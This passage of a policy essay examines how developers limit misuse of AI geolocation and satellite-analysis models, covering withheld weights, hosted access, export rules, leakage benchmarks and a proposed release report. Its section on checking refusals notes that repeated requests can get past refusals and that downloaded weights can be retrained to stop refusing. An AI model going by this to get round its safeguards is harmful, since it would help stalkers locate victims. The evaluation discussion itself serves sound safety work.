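Withholding the weights keeps everyone without the files from running the model, and nobody has to watch for breaches unless the files leak. But Haas and colleagues published nearly everything needed to build a similar model. PIGEOTTO's training set held 4,166,186 Flickr photographs from a public collection and 340,579 pictures of landmarks. The model was built on CLIP, an image network that OpenAI had already released, and *PIGEON* gives the training settings and the hardware, four ordinary data-centre processors, in its supplement. Withholding the weights therefore stopped people without technical skills, but a competent laboratory could have repeated the work.

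Haas and colleagues' decision not to release their model's weights was unlikely to stop the American military. They write that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first leading paper in five years on working out where photos were taken that had no military funding. The US Department of Defense had supported TransLocator, and the US Army had supported GeoDecoder, the strongest earlier model.

PIGEOTTO was also not the most accurate tool at the short range a stalker would need. On a test set of 3,000 varied photographs, it placed 11.3% within 1 kilometre of where they were taken, while GeoDecoder placed 12.8%. GeoCLIP, whose developers released its weights in 2023, placed about 14%. PIGEOTTO did better at long range, placing 72.4% within 750 kilometres against GeoDecoder's 61.0%. Long-range accuracy is more useful to a border official than to a stalker. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties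 Union warned that governments might use such tools to check whether somebody had visited a country on a watchlist, according to KQED's *Stanford Students Develop AI That Can Pinpoint Your Photo Locations*.

General chatbots then removed most of the remaining advantage. By April 2025, about 16 months after the news report, OpenAI's o3 was working out locations from ordinary scenes. By 2026, Anthropic's best models and the downloadable Kimi K3 were finding the right neighbourhood more often than PIGEOTTO had, though they were tested on different photographs. So the decision probably kept a free, ready-made tool for identifying countries off the internet for a year or two, but did little to protect anyone's home address.

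Closing GeoSpy to the public may still have been worthwhile, since it had attracted would-be stalkers while it was open. But withholding models also makes it harder for researchers to protect photographs, because they need models to test against. Wang and colleagues designed their protective changes around networks like GeoCLIP, which they could use because its developers had released it.

Stanley asked what a company like Google could do if students could do this. Google's own location feature then drew on roughly a million landmarks, KQED reports, although the company held 220 billion Street View images. Google's choice about that collection was the more important one, because it would have affected far more people than the Stanford students' choice and no substitute for the collection existed.

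Google published the embeddings from AlphaEarth Foundations, which are numerical summaries of the Earth's surface, but not the model itself, as Ai2 notes. Each embedding covers a whole year, so nobody can use them for predictions over shorter periods, as Herzog and colleagues point out. An analyst might find an airfield built last year but not a convoy that arrived last week. This limit protects better than a licence because it restricts even users who break the law.

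But this limit protects only while other models can't do better, and OlmoEarth accepts monthly images. TESSERA, an open model, can substitute for Google's yearly format, since it also summarises each 10-metre patch of land by year. OpenUK reports that TESSERA's team releases the weights and code as well as the summaries. The summaries carry a CC0 dedication, which waives all conditions. Users can often work with them without a graphics processor, so they don't need Google or Ai2 for cheap access.

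### Access through a company's service

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can see how customers use it and cut them off. Anthropic found and banned the account that used Claude to profile and locate Uyghurs in Syria, but nobody could have banned a person who did the same with Kimi K3 on a private computer.

To enforce its terms, a company also has to look at how customers use its products, and some companies promise customers that they won't look. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the next month it cut off some of the unit's services. Microsoft had said that it could not see what customers stored, so it depended on journalists to find out. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move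 the recordings to Amazon.

Governments can use the same control for their own ends. In March 2025 the American government suspended Ukraine's access to Maxar satellite images shared through a federal programme, and restored it soon afterwards. Anyone who relies on a hosted map in a war therefore depends on the company that hosts it and on that company's government.

Commercial decisions can remove a geolocation service by accident. In 2025 Bellingcat investigators compared 24 models on their own holiday photographs. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had won an earlier round, but OpenAI withdrew the option to choose it when it launched GPT-5, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. GPT-5 did worse, and in one case its "Thinking" mode named the wrong country for a city street that o4-mini-high had identified correctly. The withdrawal took a good tool away from both stalkers and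 human rights investigators.

Restricting users to hosted access worked better when downloadable models were much weaker. In October 2025, Qian and colleagues found that the best downloadable model, GLM-4.5V, scored 34.71%, almost 22 points below Gemini-2.5-Pro. Many other downloadable models scored close to the 18.50% expected from guessing. Kimi K3's results suggest that the gap has since narrowed.

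For satellite analysis, limits on access mostly affect small organisations. Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) says that governments and charities are already adapting the models, but that most environmental organisations don't have the engineers to run the whole process themselves. Ai2 therefore runs a service where they can label data, train a model and produce maps. It asks people to request an account and holds them responsible for everything that happens under it. A provincial police force or a small armed group without engineers might need such a service, while a national army could download the weights. This limit will weaken as models need less computation, and the 2026 Base version already needs 2.9 times fewer operations to process an image, according to *OlmoEarth v1.2* (2026).

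A drone in a jammed area can't rely on hosted access, so it has to carry its own map. The supplier could encrypt the map and make it expire after 30 days unless the customer renews it. The supplier could then refuse to renew it for an army that broke its terms, but the army could keep using the map for up to 30 days, and a skilled engineer might remove the expiry date.

### Choosing the customers

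Graylark sells GeoSpy to police but not to the public. This probably prevents some harm, because the would-be stalkers were members of the public. They could switch to a chatbot, but it might refuse to help.

Screening doesn't prevent misuse by approved customers. In 2016 an Associated Press investigation counted more than 325 cases over three years in which American police employees were fired or suspended, or resigned, for misusing confidential databases. Some had looked up former partners. A police licence for GeoSpy could therefore give a stalker in the force access to the tool.

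A seller could reduce this risk by requiring a case number for every search and letting an outside auditor check a random sample. If 1% of searches were improper and the auditor could recognise them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The check would miss misuse that a department approves of. Heinen's video about finding undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles described an official use, and a search like that would have a case number. Lawmakers would have to decide whether police may run such searches at all.

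Screening works worst for files that people can copy. Meta asks for personal details before anyone can download DINOv3, but a person who has the file can pass it to somebody Meta would have refused.

### The American export control

On 6 January 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export certain software for analysing geospatial imagery to any country except Canada. The rule applies to software specially designed to train a neural network for this purpose, and only if it has all of these functions:

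- a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in images or 3D point clouds
- processing that evens out differences in scale, colour and rotation between the examples
- training of a network to detect the object
- use of the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern

The rule applies to anyone who sends such software out of the United States. An American company can also break it by giving the source code to a foreign employee inside the country. The government can prosecute violators, and exporters have a reason to report their own mistakes because doing so can reduce the penalty. This enforcement is much stronger than that behind any licence from Ai2 or Meta.

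The rule is so narrow that it covers few products. It doesn't apply to software that leaves out the rotation step. American export rules generally don't cover published software, so Ai2 can post its training code for anyone in the world to use. Letting a foreign customer use a program on an American server generally doesn't count as exporting it either. Niantic Spatial's positioning service locates a camera and doesn't train a detector on objects that the user marks, so the rule doesn't cover it. PIGEON would be outside the rule for the same reason.

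The department put the software in a temporary category that it uses while it seeks other countries' agreement on a permanent control. Software stays in the category for a year at a time. The department extended this control in 2021 and 2022, and any extension beyond three years needs a special decision by a senior official. Those three years have passed, and it is unclear whether the control is still in force. It does not appear to have become a permanent international control.

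Even in 2020, programmers anywhere could train their own detector with free general-purpose tools such as PyTorch. The rule mainly restricted convenience, since only analysts who couldn't program needed the graphical interface. Like hosted access, it probably slowed down small foreign users more than the Chinese or Russian armies.

### Measuring location leakage

If no limit holds for long after release, developers need to know beforehand what a release would add. For models that accept photographs, the basic measure is the share of photographs that a model places within a set distance of the true location. Haas and colleagues used five distances: 1 kilometre (street), 25 (city), 200 (region), 750 (country) and 2,500 (continent). Developers should choose distances according to the harm. Border checks depend on the 750-kilometre figure and stalking on the 1-kilometre figure. A test for stalking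 should also include 100 metres, because 1 kilometre still leaves a whole neighbourhood to search.

Chatbots often answer with place names instead of coordinates. Qian and colleagues score such answers by counting the levels that match, from the country downwards, until the first mistake. If the task has five levels below the country and the model gets the province and city right but the county wrong, it scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4, even if a lower level matches.

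An average error can understate the risk to the people who are easiest to locate. In Haas and colleagues' Street View tests, the median error was under 10 kilometres in the most densely populated fifth of places and 44 kilometres overall. Developers should therefore report results separately for cities and countryside, and for different regions of the world. The test pictures should include ordinary homes and streets, and some should have been taken after the model was trained, so that it can't have memorised them.

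The size of the test matters too. The usual margin of error for a share p measured on n photographs is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Shi and colleagues tested 525 photographs, so Gemini-3-Flash's result of 25.71% has a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way. Anthropic's test used 6,000, which gives a margin of about 1.1 points at a share of 23.7%. Bellingcat's 20 photographs can help an investigator choose a tool, but they are far too few to show whether a new version leaks slightly more than the last one.

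Among developers, Anthropic has published the most complete tests of this kind. OpenAI measured coarser geolocation, such as naming the city, before it released image input for GPT-4 in 2023. Most of the other figures come from university groups that tested the models after release.

### Checking refusals

A leakage score measures what a model can do, so a second test should measure which requests it refuses. The tester can show the model the same photograph with different requests. For example, one user might ask where a holiday picture was taken, while another might write that his former girlfriend has moved and he needs her address. The tester should report the share of harmful requests the model refused and the share of harmless ones it refused by mistake, because a model that refuses everything is useless to journalists and to people sorting old family pictures.

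Testers should repeat each request, because a model that refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten has a 65% chance of answering at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). They should also read the refusals, which can still reveal the location. The study by Wang and colleagues is the main published test of this kind for geolocation, and it comes from outside the companies that make the models.

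Refusals protect only hosted models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer planning an open release should therefore report the leakage score the model would have without refusals.

A positioning service receives a picture with no explanation, so it can't screen requests by their wording, but it can refuse to locate pictures taken in certain places. Niantic Spatial could decline to return positions inside private homes, and could test this by sending the service pictures from scanned flats like De Hingh's. The company does not appear to have published such a test.

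### Comparing a model with what people already have

The danger of releasing a model depends on how much it adds to what is already available, which a developer can estimate by subtracting the best alternative's score from the new model's. Herzog and colleagues published the scores needed to do this for ship detection, although they ran the comparison to show how good OlmoEarth was. By their figures, OlmoEarth scored between 0.7 points below and 1.6 points above the best alternative. This supports Ai2's decision to publish the weights and suggests that the military clause prevents very little.

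How much a new model adds depends on what each user can already use. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a downloadable model that places 23% of Anthropic's test photographs within 1 kilometre. A customer of Anthropic would gain nothing over Claude. For a stalker whom chatbots refuse to help, the right comparison is Kimi K3, which places 16.7%, so the new model would place over a third more photographs. For a police force that already pays for GeoSpy, outsiders cannot calculate the gain, because independent figures for GeoSpy are scarce.

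Scores alone can also understate how much effort a new model saves. It may match an old model when both have plenty of labelled examples but easily beat it when examples are scarce, and a small armed group or a provincial police force will have few. The comparison should therefore include a test with few labelled examples. If the developer trained the new model on consumer data, the comparison should also include a version trained without that data, as in the test proposed for player scans.

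### Letting outsiders check

Developers choose their own test pictures and can leave out bad results, so outsiders should repeat at least some of the tests. They can already do this for public chatbots, since anybody can pay for access. Qian, Shi and Wang and their colleagues needed no permission to test models from Google and OpenAI. OlmoEarth is even easier to check because its weights are public.

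Niantic Spatial's military positioning system is harder to check. An outsider would need the version that defence customers receive, test sites that the company doesn't know in advance, and records of which scans went into the model. Neither Niantic Spatial nor Vantor appears to have published such an audit. A military buyer could demand one, but it would have little reason to share the results with the players.

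Sahoo and colleagues take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since its inspectors can enter a country's declared nuclear sites and sometimes undeclared ones. The comparison supports the principle that the inspected party shouldn't decide what inspectors see. It is weaker in practice, because enriching uranium requires large plants and rare material, while anyone can copy a model onto a laptop. Audits can work before a release or while a model stays on a company's servers. After an open release, an auditor can still measure the model but can't restrict it.

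### What the GeoLink checklist asked

*GeoLink* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a geospatial foundation model that combines overhead images with OpenStreetMap data. The team prepared the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that asks researchers to complete a checklist. They answered no when asked whether the paper discusses harmful effects on society, explaining that they used public academic datasets, handled no private data and saw no explicit negative effects. They also answered no when asked about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, because they foresaw no such risk.

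The GeoLink paper should have briefly discussed the risk of one of its own applications. The researchers trained the model to find "urban villages", old villages that Chinese cities have grown around, where many migrant workers rent cheap rooms, and mapped these villages across all of Beijing. City planners could use such a map to bring in drains and clinics. Officials could also use it to plan evictions, and in late 2017 Beijing forced tens of thousands of migrants out of cheap housing after a fatal fire. The map probably adds little risk in Beijing, because the city has its own land records.

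The researchers were right that their data identified no individuals. But the checklist's guidance asks authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application, and it suggests remedies such as controlled access. The checklist doesn't require a test, so an author who sees no such path can just write that.

The answers about the release also conflict. In one, the researchers promised to publish the code, datasets and trained models after the anonymous review. In another, they wrote that the paper released no new assets. According to the abstract, code and trained models are available. The conflict looks like haste, but a reviewer who relied on the second answer would not have known there was a release to assess.

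### A minimal release report

A short report could replace those answers with verifiable entries, mostly drawn from results a developer already has. The table lists the entries and what GeoLink's paper already provides for each.

| Entry | What the developer writes | What GeoLink's paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| Files and terms | Every file that people can download, and its licence | Code and trained models, but the checklist denies new assets |
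| Data | Sources, dates, sharpest resolution, and whether the people who supplied it knew about this use | 1,271,431 pairs of images and map data, at 0.1 to 30 metres per pixel |
| Sensitive tasks | Scores for finding people's homes, vehicles, ships or informal housing | A map of urban villages in Beijing, with no discussion of misuse |
| Location leakage | Share of photographs placed within 100 metres and 1, 25 and 750 kilometres, or a reason why the test doesn't apply | Not applicable, since the model works from images whose location is already known |
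| Refusals | Share of harmful and harmless requests refused, or "none" for downloadable weights | None |
| Best alternative | The same tasks on the best model that people can already get, including a run with few examples | 48.48 against 39.08 for Scale-MAE, with a tenth of the training examples |
| Outside check | Who repeated which tests, and whether they could publish freely | None |
| Decision | The result that would have stopped the release, set before the tests | None |

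The comparison with Scale-MAE, an earlier model, comes from a test of dividing cities into zones such as homes, factories and farmland. It shows that GeoLink helps most where labelled examples are scarce, which also matters for misuse. The researchers published the figure but had no reason to connect it with risk.

A positioning system like Niantic Spatial's would need some different entries. The company would give the same error figures as in the test proposed for player scans and say whether the system works offline. It would also name the kinds of customer it sells to, including armed forces, though disclosure laws don't require this.

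The report has to be short enough for small groups to write. Bai and colleagues didn't report error bars because they lacked the resources, so they could not have paid for a large audit. For GeoLink, the report would take an afternoon to write, apart from the outside check and a fuller test of sensitive tasks. The outside check could be limited to models that beat the best alternative on a sensitive task by a margin fixed in advance, such as five points. That would exempt most satellite models but cover a downloadable geolocation model that beat Kimi K3 by that much.

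Developers are unlikely to volunteer a report that could delay their release. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conferences and the websites that host models could require disclosure and enforce conditions of use. NeurIPS already collects a checklist and could add the report's entries to it. Hosting sites could refuse to list a model without a completed report, which would also cover developers who never submit to a conference. Companies that sell only to armies use neither conferences nor hosting sites, so they would have to complete the report only if the buyer put it in the contract.
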